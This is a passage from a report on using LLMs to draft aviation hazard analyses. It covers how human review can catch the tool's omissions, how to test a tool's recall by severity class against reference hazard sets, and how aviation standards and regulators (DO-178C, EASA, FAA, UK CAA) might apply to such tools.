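The second and third arrangements both have a figure of 2 because each combines two independent lists. The Cranfield team recommended listing hazards first in meetings that use old incident reports. Neither Qi and colleagues nor Iyenghar tested this, so the evidence for it comes mainly from the cockpit experiments, where people without an aid missed far fewer of the critical events. Listing hazards first gives up most of the time the tool could save. A manufacturer could keep more of that saving by doing it only for functions whose loss might be hazardous or catastrophic, but someone must already have recognised those functions. The team should also save its list before opening the draft, since people who know that a longer list is coming may not try very hard.

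Having the AI challenge a finished list protects the team's thinking just as well, but the result depends on how the AI is used. If it looks for gaps in the team's list, it may do no better than GPT-5.4, which found 21% of missing functionality in Song's test, or about 2 in every 10 omissions. The AI would probably do better if it wrote its own list without seeing the team's, and the team then compared the two. The team also has to be willing to accept suggestions after it has finished its work. Diemert and Weber got useful ideas even from ChatGPT's wrong answers, but a team close to a deadline may be less patient.

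A second reviewer working separately helps more if the two reviewers tend to miss different hazards. If each missed 60% of the tool's 10 omissions independently, 3.6 would remain on average. If the draft steered both of them in the same direction, they would miss the same 6. The two-person crews in *Automation bias and errors* did no better than individuals, but they were monitoring events together, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from working apart. It would be better for the second person to write a list without seeing the draft. They would find 80% of the 6 hazards the first reviewer missed, leaving 1.2 on average, but they would have to do a full analysis.

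Recording reasons for rejections protects real hazards from careless deletion and lets a later reviewer reopen the decision. But if rejecting an entry requires a written reason and accepting it requires one click, a tired reviewer will accept more entries. Requiring a short reason for accepted severity classes as well would remove that incentive, but would add several hours to the review of a long list. Neither rule helps reviewers find hazards missing from the list, because they write reasons only for entries that exist.

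Correcting the analysis at each step, as in the best of the three ChatGPT arrangements, has the most direct published support. It catches an incomplete control structure before the tool builds a hundred entries on it. But the reviewers see every intermediate draft, so by the end they may find it harder than an outsider would to imagine the system differently. For the most severe functions, it would make sense to also get a list from someone who has seen none of the drafts.

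### Competence, time and authority

These arrangements work only if the reviewer could have done the analysis without the tool. Someone who knows STPA but not aircraft brakes can see that a UCA lacks a context, but not that the analysis omits the emergency brakes. Qi and colleagues found that their most effective arrangement also demanded the most skill. A company that buys a tool because it has too few experienced analysts may therefore have too few people who can review the results.

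Reviewers also need enough time to check the tool's output. In the tests at Iowa State, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 183 UCAs per system. At five minutes each, a reviewer would need about 15 hours only to judge them. A reviewer given one seven-hour day would have just over two minutes for each and no time to look for gaps. A project manager who has watched the tool produce the draft in minutes may not see why the review should take longer than a day.

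Nouri and colleagues deal with volume differently. Their tool uses GPT-4 to do a complete car hazard analysis in less than a day, and people review it only at the end. In the last step, GPT-4 sorts the hazardous events into four groups and picks the five most representative in each. Twenty events are much easier to read than hundreds, but a reviewer who saw only those 20 would be letting the model decide which hazards deserve attention. An unusual event might be the most valuable one in the analysis, but GPT-4 is unlikely to pick it as representative.

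A reviewer who finds a problem must also be able to delay the project until someone has resolved it. This authority is especially important because the company remains legally responsible for the result, even if AI wrote the first draft. The junior engineer who kept quiet in Leong, Kelly and Alexander's hypothetical meeting might find it even harder to object to a polished draft that his manager had already praised. Managers can use a survey to find out whether staff feel able to speak up. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* (2024) uses a 48-question survey from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, to consider how AI assistants might affect safety culture. One statement in the survey is that staff would talk to a colleague they saw behaving unsafely. An airline could add a similar statement about rejecting an AI tool's output.

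### Loss of skill

Engineers learn to spot missing hazards partly by drafting analyses and having senior colleagues point out what they left out. If an LLM writes the first draft, junior engineers may go straight to reviewing without the knowledge that reviewing requires. The effect would appear slowly, because today's senior reviewers learned before the tools existed. A company could use AI drafts successfully for ten years and then find that the people replacing those reviewers are much more likely than their predecessors to accept the draft as written.

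Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots’ Performance* (2014) reports on a study indicating that pilots who rely too much on automation can lose the critical thinking they need to adapt to unexpected situations. Hazard analysts who rely on AI could plausibly suffer a similar loss, since they spend much of their time imagining such situations. Unlike the pilots, who had the skill and let it decline, a junior analyst might never acquire it. Analysts would need some equivalent of the simulators in which pilots can practise.

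Junior engineers could write complete hazard lists for a few systems each year before they see the AI's version. A senior engineer could then go through the differences with them, along with any hazards that both lists missed. This takes two people's time, but it also gives the project a separate human list, which would otherwise be hard to justify on cost.

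## Testing a tool before relying on it

An organisation needs to measure how many hazards the tool misses to know how many its reviewers will have to catch. It can do this by running the tool on systems whose hazards it already knows fairly well. The test has to resemble the job the tool will do, so the organisation should begin by writing down what that job is.

### Stating the intended use

Saying that a tool "supports hazard identification" is too vague to test. A brake manufacturer might instead write that the tool will draft failure conditions for the system-level FHA of airliner wheel brakes, using the requirements available before detailed design, and that two brake engineers will compare the draft with a list they have already made. If the company later used the tool on cabin air systems, or stopped asking the engineers for their own list, the test results would no longer apply.

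The statement should name the documents the tool will read, because they can affect the score more than the choice of model does. Ihshaish, Mayhew and colleagues (2026), in *The record is part of the task*, studied 5,792 repairs of a type of cockpit display. Each repair had a customer's complaint, a technician's report written after diagnosis, and a repair note recording the work done. They trained models to predict from one of these texts which parts the workshop had replaced. Macro-F1 ranged from 0.33 to 0.91 depending on the text, and the scores for the complaint and the technician's report differed by 0.46. Changing the type of model made much less difference. A company that wants to order parts before a unit arrives has only the complaint, so it could not use a high score on the repair note to judge whether the tool would work.

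A hazard test can go wrong in the same way, because the final design documents of an older aircraft already contain the safeguards that its original hazard analysis led to. An LLM that reads a requirement to power the brakes and their warning separately can easily infer that losing both together is a hazard. The tool should therefore get the system description as it stood when the original team began work.

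### Building a reference set

Nobody has a complete list of any real aircraft's hazards. An organisation can still collect hazards it has good reason to think are real, and measure what share of them the tool finds.

A manufacturer can start by testing the tool on its own past analyses. It can take the FHA of an older aircraft, add hazards found later in flight tests or service, and keep all of it from the tool. The later hazards are especially valuable because the original team missed them. The manufacturer also has to check that any database the tool searches doesn't contain a similar analysis, such as one for a sister aircraft with nearly the same brakes. If another company runs the model, the manufacturer needs an assurance that its analyses won't become training data. Otherwise, it may be able to use them for testing only once.

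Engineers can create more test cases by deleting known hazards from a system's documents. For example, they could remove every mention of losing the brakes without a warning, including the related requirement and fault tree, but leave the wiring diagram that shows a shared power supply. The tool should find the hazard from the diagram. A deletion can leave an accidental clue, such as a gap in the numbering, or remove facts the tool needs to identify the hazard. Someone who didn't make the deletions should check for both problems.

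Testers who make up cases can include as many examples of a rare error as they need. Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, did this for readbacks, in which a pilot repeats a controller's instruction. They wrote 1,000 readbacks, 100 of each of ten types, such as a wrong altitude or a missing condition. A sample of ordinary radio traffic might have contained hardly any of the dangerous types. The researchers warn that their set can't be used to estimate how often such errors happen in live traffic. A set of deleted hazards has the same limitation.

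The same technique can test the reviewers. If a company removes ten real hazards from an AI draft and its reviewers notice four, the company can use that result in place of the 60% assumed in this report's earlier examples.

### Why famous accidents make poor tests

Describing the 737 MAX to a tool and checking whether it predicts the crashes is a poor test, because LLMs' training data almost certainly mentions MCAS many times. A model that names a false angle-of-attack reading as the cause may be reproducing the accident reports, and changing the aircraft's name won't help much if the description still mentions software that moves the stabiliser based on one sensor's readings. Even a model trained on nothing about the crashes would benefit from the tester's hindsight, since someone who knows the cause tends to include the details that matter and leave out hundreds that don't.

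Less famous material can also appear in a model's training data. The reports that Mascia and colleagues withheld to test HaGen come from ASRS, a public database, so some of them may have been in the underlying models' original training data.

Accidents that happened after the model's training data ends are a better test. *Building Trust in the Skies* (2026) describes this cutoff as a weakness of LLMs in aviation, because they lack information from recent incident bulletins and airworthiness directives, which are mandatory safety orders. But the cutoff is useful for testing, provided the tool can't search the web. The tester should use documents from before the accident and ask for all the system's hazards, without hinting at the one involved in the accident.

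Few accidents after the model's training cutoff are available for testing, because investigators often take a year or more to establish a cause, and by then a newer model may have replaced the one under test. Testers can add serious incidents that never made the news. They can also compare the tool's recall on accidents before and after the cutoff. If it finds 90% of the older ones and 60% of the newer ones, memorization probably explains part of the higher score, although the newer accidents may be harder.

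### Measuring recall and precision by severity class

Before scoring a tool, testers need rules for deciding when two entries describe the same hazard. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) describes how safety auditors compared the hazard logs of two contractors competing to supply the British Ministry of Defence with equipment for a land vehicle. Some entries were easy to match, but others were harder. For example, one contractor wrote "Human error" while the other listed a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate technical publications. If one vague entry counts as finding all three, a tool can score well by being vague. A stricter rule would give credit only when an entry is specific enough for an engineer to act on.

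Average recall is misleading because catastrophic hazards are usually a small part of the list. Here are two invented tools tested on the same 100 hazards:

| Severity class | Hazards in the set | Found by tool A | Found by tool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Hazardous | 15 | 12 | 15 |
| Major | 40 | 39 | 35 |
| Minor | 40 | 40 | 31 |
| All | 100 | 93 | 86 |

Tool A has the better average but misses three of the five hazards that could destroy the aircraft. Tool B misses only hazards rated major or minor.

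Giving serious items more weight helps, but not always enough. Chang and colleagues had 40 air traffic controllers rate how serious it would be to misunderstand each part of an instruction, and used the ratings as weights. An answer with the wrong altitude still scored 0.68 out of 1 on a weighted average, because the rest of it was right. The same answer scored 0.02 on a geometric average, which multiplies the parts together so that one serious error pulls down the whole score. The geometric average also correlated better with controllers' judgements of which answers were acceptable (0.68, compared with 0.59 for the weighted average and 0.44 for ordinary F1). For a hazard list, it is simpler to report each severity class separately and not let correct items elsewhere make up for a missed catastrophic hazard.

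The testers should score the severity ratings separately from the search for hazards. Chang and colleagues report how often a model rates a risk lower than it should, which is more useful than overall accuracy because underrating is the more dangerous error. In *SAFARI*, when the Qwen model with the highest accuracy wrote out its reasoning, its accuracy on the final risk level more than doubled, but its macro-F1 for severity fell from 0.509 to 0.238.

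To measure precision, experts should judge the entries that match nothing in the reference set, without knowing whether a person or the tool wrote them. Those they accept as real hazards go into the reference set for the next test.

### What a perfect score proves

If a tool finds all 60 hazards in a representative test, its true miss rate could still be about 5%. A tool that misses a share p of hazards has a probability of (1 − p)⁶⁰ of finding all 60. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives:

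p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 0.049

If a tool finds all 60 hazards in a test, the organisation can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below about 5%, because a tool with a higher miss rate would get a perfect score less than 5% of the time. If the tool misses one of the 60, the upper limit rises to about 8%. For larger tests with no misses, dividing 3 by the number of hazards gives a close estimate of the upper limit. To show a miss rate below 1%, a tool would therefore have to find every hazard in a test of about 300.

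The limits for individual severity classes are much weaker. If only six of the 60 hazards are catastrophic and the tool finds them all, its miss rate for catastrophic hazards could be as high as 39%. Few companies have 300 catastrophic failure conditions to test with, and the 10⁻⁹ target was derived by assuming no more than a hundred for an entire aircraft.

The calculation also treats the hazards as independent tests, but hazards from the same system aren't independent. A tool that interprets a brake diagram correctly may find all 60 of the brake system's hazards, while a single misreading could make it miss 20. Six hazards from each of ten systems are better evidence than 60 from one. For catastrophic hazards, even a good test result is therefore a weak reason to stop having people make a separate list.

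### Estimating how many hazards nobody found

A new aircraft has no reference set, but two separate lists of hazards can give a rough idea of how many are missing from both. The method is capture-recapture, which biologists use to count animals. They tag some animals, release them, and later check what share of a second catch has tags.

Suppose the AI finds 40 hazards, the team finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The AI found 24 of the team's 30, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all the hazards, the total is 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50. In general, the estimate is the product of the two list lengths divided by the overlap:

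40 × 30 / 24 = 50

The two lists together contain 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different hazards, so an estimated total of 50 leaves about 4 unfound. Even if the lists are independent, chance could easily move that estimate by about five in either direction.

A larger error arises if the AI and the team tend to find the same hazards. For example, a system might have 70 hazards, 30 obvious and 40 subtle. The AI finds 27 of the obvious ones and 13 of the subtle ones, while the team finds 24 and 6. Even if their choices within each group are independent, about 24 hazards will be on both lists, because most of what either finds is obvious. The totals are again 40 for the AI, 30 for the team and 24 for both, so the estimate is again 50, but about 24 hazards remain unfound instead of 4. This kind of overlap seems likely because LLMs have learned so much from engineers' writing.

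*Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022), which uses the method to count medical cases, notes that independence is often questionable in practice and that wrong assumptions about it bias the result. Software engineers have used the method to estimate how many defects their inspections missed, but *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* reports that it tends to give extreme overestimates or underestimates. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) reports that suitable estimates need at least four inspectors. With only an AI list and a team list, an estimate of 15 missing hazards is a good reason to keep looking, but the search shouldn't end just because the estimate is zero.

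The defence contractors' logs show how much the estimated total can depend on which entries an auditor treats as matching. Halfway through the project, the logs listed 45 and 33 hazards for the basic system, with 22 in common, which gives 56 different hazards and an estimated total of 67.5. At the end, a second auditor who hadn't seen the earlier results counted 40 and 41, with 35 in common, for an estimated total of 46.9. This is lower than the 56 hazards already listed at the halfway point. Caseley and colleagues suggest that the process had matured, and the contractors may well have merged or ruled out some entries. But an auditor who matched entries more generously would also have found more in common, which lowers the estimate.

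### Repeating the runs

Because the tool's output can vary between runs, the testers should run it perhaps ten times on the same description and count how often each hazard appears. A catastrophic hazard that appears in seven of the ten runs has roughly a 30% chance of being absent from the one draft an analyst uses. Combining the ten lists would hide these omissions, so the testers should combine them only if analysts will do the same in real work.

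They should also check which hazards appear, because a steady total can conceal changes in content. Tetteh and colleagues ran their tool three times on its own description at each strength of constitution, and used keywords to check which of 29 safety principles came up. The number of UCAs varied by about 18% with no constitution and by only 2.4% with the full one. But the runs agreed less about which principles came up with the full constitution, scoring 0.54 compared with 0.75 without one, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Three runs are too few to be sure of that difference, but they are enough to show that the content can vary even when the count barely changes.

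All the model calls in that study cost only tens of dollars, but matching ten long lists to a reference set by hand takes a long time. Testers could save time by checking every run for catastrophic and hazardous conditions and only one or two runs for the rest. They should also try changes that shouldn't matter, such as reordering the paragraphs of the description.

### Setting acceptance limits

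The organisation should set the pass mark before anyone sees the scores, or it may be tempted to accept whatever the tool achieves. The pass mark depends on the intended use. Omissions matter much more if the tool writes the first draft than if it only adds to a list the team has already written, in which case low recall wastes some time but does little harm.

In the earlier example, people miss 20% of hazards when working alone and 60% of the tool's omissions when reading its draft. At those rates, the tool has to miss less than 0.20 ÷ 0.60 = 33% of hazards to avoid making things worse. A company that wants to halve its omissions needs a tool that misses less than 17%. A test of 60 hazards can show this with 95% confidence only if the tool misses no more than 4. Missing 10 would put the measured rate right at the limit, which is very little evidence that the true rate is below it.

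Averages aren't enough here either, so the company might also require that the tool find every catastrophic hazard in the set in every run, and never rate one of them two severity classes too low. It can base the precision requirement on how many bad entries its reviewers have time to reject. If they can reject 40 in the hours available, a tool that produces 150 fails, however good its recall is.

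### Retesting after a change

A pass applies only to the version tested. The organisation should repeat the test whenever the model, the prompt or the data the tool searches changes. IET recommends running automated tests against the original pass criteria after a model changes. It also suggests that if a person would need to pass a competency test to do certain work, an AI assistant doing that work could have its own competency criteria and regular retests. Regular retests can also reveal unannounced changes to a hosted model.

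Comparing only the totals can hide a loss. If the old version found 55 of 60 hazards and the new one finds 57, the new one may have found five more but missed three that the old one found, including a catastrophic one that users had come to rely on the tool to find. The testers should examine each hazard that the new version no longer finds.

A reference set also becomes a less reliable test over time. Developers who adjust a prompt until it passes are fitting it to the hazards in that set, so the organisation should keep some cases that the developers never see. A new model may have been trained on accidents that happened after the old model's training cutoff, and the testers then have to replace those accidents with more recent ones.

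### Keeping records

To repeat a run, an assessor needs the exact model version and settings, the full prompts, the system description, any documents the tool retrieved and the unedited output. To repeat a test, they also need the reference set and the decisions about which entries matched. The records should include what reviewers added, changed or deleted, so that an investigator can later tell whether the tool omitted a hazard or a person removed it.

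Constitutional Meta-STPA stores only digital fingerprints of its prompts and answers unless the user asks for more, which protects confidential designs. An assessor can use a fingerprint to check that a saved answer is the original, but can't recover a lost answer from it, so fingerprints can't replace the text. Complete records let the assessor see what the analysts saw, though they may not allow an exact repeat, because the company that owns the model may have withdrawn it.

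### Comparing later incidents with the hazard list

Once the aircraft is in service, every incident is another test of the hazard list. Caseley and colleagues describe a measure from earlier research by Suokas called "validity", which is the share of the hazards in accident reports that the analysis had already identified. If a brake system has 50 reported incidents in two years and 46 match an entry on the list, the list's validity so far is 92%.

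The match should cover more than the hazard's name. Uncommanded operation of MCAS was on Boeing's list, so a simple comparison would have counted the hazard behind the Lion Air crash as found. A more useful comparison would also check whether the list gave the right severity and the actual cause.

The percentage will usually overstate how well the tool performs, because most incident reports describe common, minor problems. A list can match all 50 incidents and still omit a catastrophic hazard that hasn't yet caused an incident. Caseley and colleagues point out that a system's accidents may not have revealed every hazard even after it has gone out of service. The individual mismatches are more useful than the percentage. If an incident reveals a hazard that the tool missed, the manufacturer should check for the same omission in every other analysis drafted with that tool. The airline will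 often learn of the incident first, so it has to pass the report on to the manufacturer.

### How far published aviation tests go

Published aviation tests cover parts of this procedure. The HaGen study is among the closest. It withheld reports and repeated each request 20 times, but it scored resemblance to past reports instead of recall. The FAA uses fictional reports to test whether its tool sorts a report correctly.

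Other tests concern classification or language. *Utilizing AI for Aviation Post-Accident Analysis Classification* (2025) tested how well models identify the phase of flight from accident reports, and one model was right 83.2% of the time on NTSB data. Ihshaish and colleagues tested models on ASRS reports as well as repairs, and pointed out a weakness in the ASRS labels. The analyst who chooses a report's primary problem also writes its synopsis, so a model that reads the synopsis may be picking up the analyst's conclusion. Chang and colleagues come closest to scoring errors by their consequences, but their models interpret radio instructions rather than look for hazards.

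None of these tests uses an independent reference set to measure what share of an aircraft system's hazards a tool finds in each severity class. Manufacturers may have run such tests privately, since the best reference sets are confidential. Until somebody publishes results from one, a company buying a tool has to run its own test or ask the supplier for evidence.

### Whether human teams should take the same test

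Engineers may point out that human teams are rarely tested this way. The few measurements that exist show that people also miss hazards and disagree about severity. In the defence project, each contractor's final log contained an estimated 85% to 88% of the hazards, and one log omitted excessive vibration, an ordinary hazard. The contractors gave the same severity to only 23 of the 35 hazards they shared, and two ratings were three classes apart, although differences in their designs explained some of the gaps. In Suokas's experiments, HAZOP had a validity of 71%, and in one case the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards.

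These figures are a good reason not to demand perfection from a tool, and to give the team the same test, with the same documents and reference set. A company that tests only the tool could reject one that misses 15% of hazards and keep a team that misses 20%. Cost has been the main obstacle, because two lists normally require two teams. The Ministry of Defence had two only because its contractors were competing, and each spent about 350 hours on the early safety work that included the first hazard list. An AI list costs much less than a second team's list, but is probably less independent.

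There are still reasons to test a tool more thoroughly than a team. A team has qualifications and a record on earlier projects, and colleagues can ask its members why they left something out. A team's blind spots also affect only the projects it works on. If twenty manufacturers use the same model to draft their analyses, a hazard the model consistently misses could be absent from all twenty.

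## What regulators and standards require

No American, European or British aviation rule appears to deal specifically with AI that drafts a hazard list. Most of the new rules and guidance concern AI that becomes part of an aircraft or is used in live operations, such as software that detects other traffic through a camera. One example is the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems*. An analyst's drafting tool is used only in the office, so it falls mainly under older requirements, which cover software tools in general and the companies that submit safety assessments.

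### When a software tool needs qualification

The most detailed rules on developers' tools are in DO-178C, the aircraft software standard, and DO-330, its companion on tools. Developers must qualify a tool if they use it to eliminate, reduce or automate a process that DO-178C requires, and don't verify its output as the standard prescribes. Qualification means showing that the tool gives at least as much confidence as the process it replaces. A compiler, which translates source code into instructions for the computer, usually needs no qualification because developers test the translated program anyway.

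How much evidence the developer needs depends on what the tool could do wrong and on the assurance level of the aircraft software. DO-178C has three criteria, and each leads to a tool qualification level (TQL), from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5:

| Criterion | Example | Software level A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The tool's output becomes part of the aircraft software, so the tool could insert an error | A program that writes brake-control code from a diagram | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
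| 2. The tool automates a check and could miss an error, and the developer uses its result to drop some other check or development step | An analyser that proves a fault can't occur, so the developer removes the code that guarded against it | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3. The tool could miss an error, but the developer drops nothing else because of it | A program that measures whether the tests ran every statement | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

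At TQL-5, the user writes down what the tool has to do in its intended use and tests whether it does, but needs no evidence of how the tool was built. From TQL-4 upwards, someone also has to supply evidence from the tool's development, starting with its detailed requirements. TQL-1 is about as demanding as level A is for the aircraft software itself.

### Could an LLM qualify?

DO-178C covers software development, which comes after the functional hazard assessment. Its criteria therefore apply to a hazard-drafting tool only by analogy, although DO-330 is intended for use outside aircraft software too.

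The two SAE standards that cover the hazard assessment, ARP4754B and ARP4761A, appear to have no comparable scheme for qualifying tools. ARP4761A does have an appendix on model-based safety analysis, in which a program derives combinations of failures from a model of the system. Engineers can inspect that model, and it should give the same result each time, but neither is true of an LLM. ARP4754B requires the developer to validate that the aircraft's requirements, including those from the safety assessment, are correct and complete. A hazard list drafted by an LLM has to pass the same validation as one written by engineers.

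If a manufacturer did apply the DO-178C criteria, the same LLM could fall at either end of the scale, depending on how engineers used it. Suppose engineers write their own hazard list for the wheel brakes and then ask the LLM what they missed. The LLM could overlook something, but nobody has dropped a step because of it, so the closest match is criterion 3 and TQL-5. If the engineers stop writing their own list because the LLM has checked the design, criterion 2 fits better. If the designers build to the LLM's entries without verifying them, any error goes directly into the aircraft's requirements. That resembles criterion 1, which means TQL-1 for brakes at level A.

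An LLM could plausibly reach TQL-5 for a narrow task, such as flagging entries that lack a severity class. Reaching it for "list every catastrophic failure condition of this system" would be much harder, because the user would have to test the tool against a complete list, which nobody has. Even a tool that found all of 60 known hazards could still have a miss rate of about 5%. Variation between runs is another obstacle. DO-178B, the 1992 edition of the software standard, allowed developers to qualify only deterministic tools, which give the same output for the same input in the same environment. An LLM's output can vary even with its randomness set to zero, as Claude Sonnet 4's did in the tests at Iowa State.

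The higher levels look out of reach for now. An engineer can trace a line in an ordinary program to the requirement it implements, but an LLM's answer comes from billions of numbers set during training, none of which can be traced to a requirement. The company that trained the model would also have to open its development records to an aircraft manufacturer.

A manufacturer might instead qualify only the conventional software around the LLM. DO-330 allows a developer to qualify only the functions it relies on, if the tool's other functions can't interfere with them. In Constitutional Meta-STPA, for example, an ordinary program creates slots for the LLM to fill and checks that each one is filled. A manufacturer could test that program thoroughly and rely on it never to skip a listed control action. Engineers would still have to verify what the LLM wrote in the slots and check whether the list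 of control actions was complete.

### What counts as verifying a hazard list

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed a similar principle for AI tools. In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) proposes that a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If an organisation relies on the output in a safety-related activity without that verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The proposal covers AI tools used by approved organisations, including aircraft designers and airlines. The paper is the clearest official statement so far on tools of this kind, but it is for discussion and creates no requirement.

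The meaning of "fully and independently" is important for a hazard list because nobody can test the list for completeness the way an engineer can test generated code against its requirements. In the earlier example of 50 hazards, six were still missing after a reviewer read the draft. A company could call that draft "verified" because an expert had approved every line.

On a stricter reading, only a separate search for hazards counts as full verification. A manufacturer would then have to qualify the tool unless its engineers listed the hazards before opening the draft, and an LLM probably could not pass qualification. The stricter reading fits the purpose of the principle better, but following it would use up most of the time the tool saves. EASA's paper doesn't choose between the two readings, but it warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

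### EASA's AI levels

EASA sorts AI by how a person and the system share the work. The main levels come from its AI roadmap of May 2023. The blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) explains how the agency divides them further. The examples in the table are illustrations, and EASA has not classified any of them:

| Level | What the AI does | How a hazard tool might fit |
|---|---|---|
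| 0 | Gathers and analyses information with no direct user and no link to a decision | Standardises aircraft names in an incident database |
| 1A | Improves what a person perceives or understands | Proposes accident scenarios for an analyst to consider |
| 1B | Helps a person choose a decision or action | Suggests a severity class |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically while a person oversees it and can override it | Closes incident reports it judges harmless, unless an analyst objects |
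| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | Adds hazards to the log and assigns controls without review |

Mascia and colleagues' own classification of HaGen is Level 1A, a low level of autonomy. This seems reasonable for a tool that only proposes scenarios, although the plausibility score complicates it slightly. An analyst with two hundred scenarios and time for fifty will probably read the highest-scoring ones first, so the tool affects which hazards get attention.

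The AI level describes how much authority a tool has, not how much harm its errors could do. A Level 1A tool that omits the hazard of losing braking without a warning could contribute to the same accident as a Level 3 tool with the same omission. EASA therefore sets an assurance level separately, according to how much damage a failure could cause.

Mascia and colleagues describe HaGen as a possible support for an existing means of compliance or as a candidate for an alternative one, which is a way of satisfying a rule other than the one the authority has published. They don't claim that a manufacturer could use HaGen's output as evidence for certification today. They write that before an authority could accept HaGen, someone would have to validate it on real certification programmes and define the conditions it is designed for, including what its training data covers and which outcomes it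 can handle. The user would also have to watch for invented content and changes in the model's behaviour.

### The proposed European rules

EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They set out general specifications for the assurance, human factors and ethics of Level 1 and 2 AI, and adapt requirements from the EU's AI Act for aviation. The public comment period closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb reported that EASA had not yet published its responses.

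EASA's first regulatory proposal on AI doesn't say how the specifications apply to a particular airline or manufacturer. EASA has left that to a second proposal, which will link the general framework to existing aviation regulations, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) gave 2026 as the planned date for the second proposal.

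The concept paper that EASA released on 3 June 2026 adds Level 3 AI, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and symbolic AI (reasoning from explicit rules and facts). EASA took comments on it until 12 August (EASA, 2026). According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the paper also covers LLMs but strictly limits how critical their use can be. A concept paper is guidance on what rules might look like, so manufacturers can use it to prepare but do not have to follow it.

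It is unclear whether any of this covers a tool that drafts hazard analyses, but there are reasons to think it will. Such a tool resembles Level 1, and EASA says its AI rulemaking will affect approved design organisations, the companies that write certification safety assessments. The likely early uses listed in the September paper also include AI tools that "help identify emerging risks".

Other evidence suggests that EASA may treat analysts' tools separately. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides from an EASA representative, lists "trustworthy AI tools" as a separate strand of work from the rulemaking. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a post on a blog for drone pilots, reports that the first proposal excludes hybrid AI with a high safety impact and AI verification tools that lack independent human checks. Waller's slides give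 LLMs as an example of hybrid AI.

If the blog is right, an LLM that checked a hazard list for completeness, with nobody checking its answer, would fall outside the proposed specifications. The manufacturer would then have no ready-made way to show that the tool was trustworthy and would have to persuade the authority some other way, though this would not determine whether the tool was legal. A tool would face less difficulty if engineers independently verified its output, which is consistent with the September paper.

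The AI Act probably matters little for such a tool. Its strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems, which include many safety components. Under the amended definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, a safety component is still a component of a product or of an AI system. A program that helps an engineer write a document is not a component of the aircraft, even though the document influences the design.

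### Duties in the United States

In the United States, the broadest duty to identify hazards in operations comes from Part 5 of the federal aviation regulations, which requires a safety management system. Part 5 has long covered scheduled airlines, and in 2024 the FAA extended it to charter operators, some air tour operators, and manufacturers that hold both the type and production certificates for a product.

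Part 5 doesn't mention AI, but several of its duties apply however a company finds its hazards:

- **Finding hazards.** The company has to analyse its systems, including their environment, people and equipment, and maintain a process for identifying hazards within that analysis.
- **Managing change.** It has to assess the risks of new systems and of revisions to existing ones.
- **Checking performance.** It has to monitor its operations, run a confidential reporting system for employees, and evaluate whether its safety management system works.
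- **Keeping records.** It has to keep the results of its risk management for as long as the resulting control remains relevant, and the results of its safety assurance for at least five years.

Suppose an airline replaces two people who sort crew reports with an LLM. The airline could reasonably treat this as a change to assess, because an unread report may hide a hazard. It should then also check the LLM's performance, for instance by having an analyst read a sample of the reports the model set aside. But an airline could argue that the sorting software is office equipment and that it still has a process for identifying hazards, as Part 5 requires. Part 5 sets no minimum recall for that process. Its record-keeping duty covers results, so an airline could comply without keeping the prompts or the model version.

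The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) mostly concerns AI inside aircraft and other aviation systems. It separates AI that stops learning before it enters service from AI that continues to learn, and recommends starting with low-risk uses. It also covers the use of AI to improve safety, which would include hazard analysis. One of its principles is to treat AI as a tool rather than personify it, and to assign responsibility to humans. The roadmap is a plan, so it places no duty on a manufacturer that drafts an FHA with an LLM.

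The FAA may also use AI in its own certification work. Daleo (2026), in *Bedford*, reports that FAA head Bryan Bedford told an industry meeting in November that the agency was exploring AI to help certify new kinds of aircraft, such as electric air taxis. This was a statement of interest, alongside ideas for monitoring space launches and predicting weather.

The risks and benefits of AI would depend heavily on how the FAA used it. Using AI to find the right regulation for an engineer poses a fairly small risk. Using it to review a manufacturer's hazard analysis could be useful, but less so if the manufacturer drafted the analysis with a model that makes similar errors. FAA reviewers would need to know which model the manufacturer had used, and no current rule appears to require the manufacturer to disclose it.

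### The British approach

The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) published its AI strategy in November 2024, with separate parts on regulating the industry's AI and on the CAA's own use of AI. *CAA's Response to Emerging AI-Enabled Automation* (2024) takes a principles-based approach. The CAA expects to consider the implications of any use of AI that affects what it regulates. That is broad enough to cover an airline's hazard identification tool, but the strategy sets no test for such a tool.

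The UK CAA's rules for its own staff are more specific. *The CAA's Response to Emerging AI-Enabled Automation Part B* (2024) forbids them to rely solely on information, data or calculations from AI tools, and tells them to validate the sources and be open about where reused information came from. These interim rules cover consumer tools such as ChatGPT until the CAA has assessed the risks of particular tools. The document lists support for identifying risks as one possible use of AI, and commits the CAA to the standards it expects of industry.

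Since spring 2026, the UK CAA has been piloting AI to sort and label the tens of thousands of mandatory occurrence reports it receives each month. It has also explored using AI to extract information from accident investigation reports and to help staff review the evidence for new drone operations. As with the FAA's report-mapping tool, errors in rare types of report could go unnoticed. A rule against relying solely on AI helps catch these errors only if someone reads some of the reports without the AI's labels.

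In 2026/27 the CAA is also mapping how the aviation industry uses AI and looking for gaps and overlaps in the rules. This suggests it has not yet decided whether its existing rules are sufficient.

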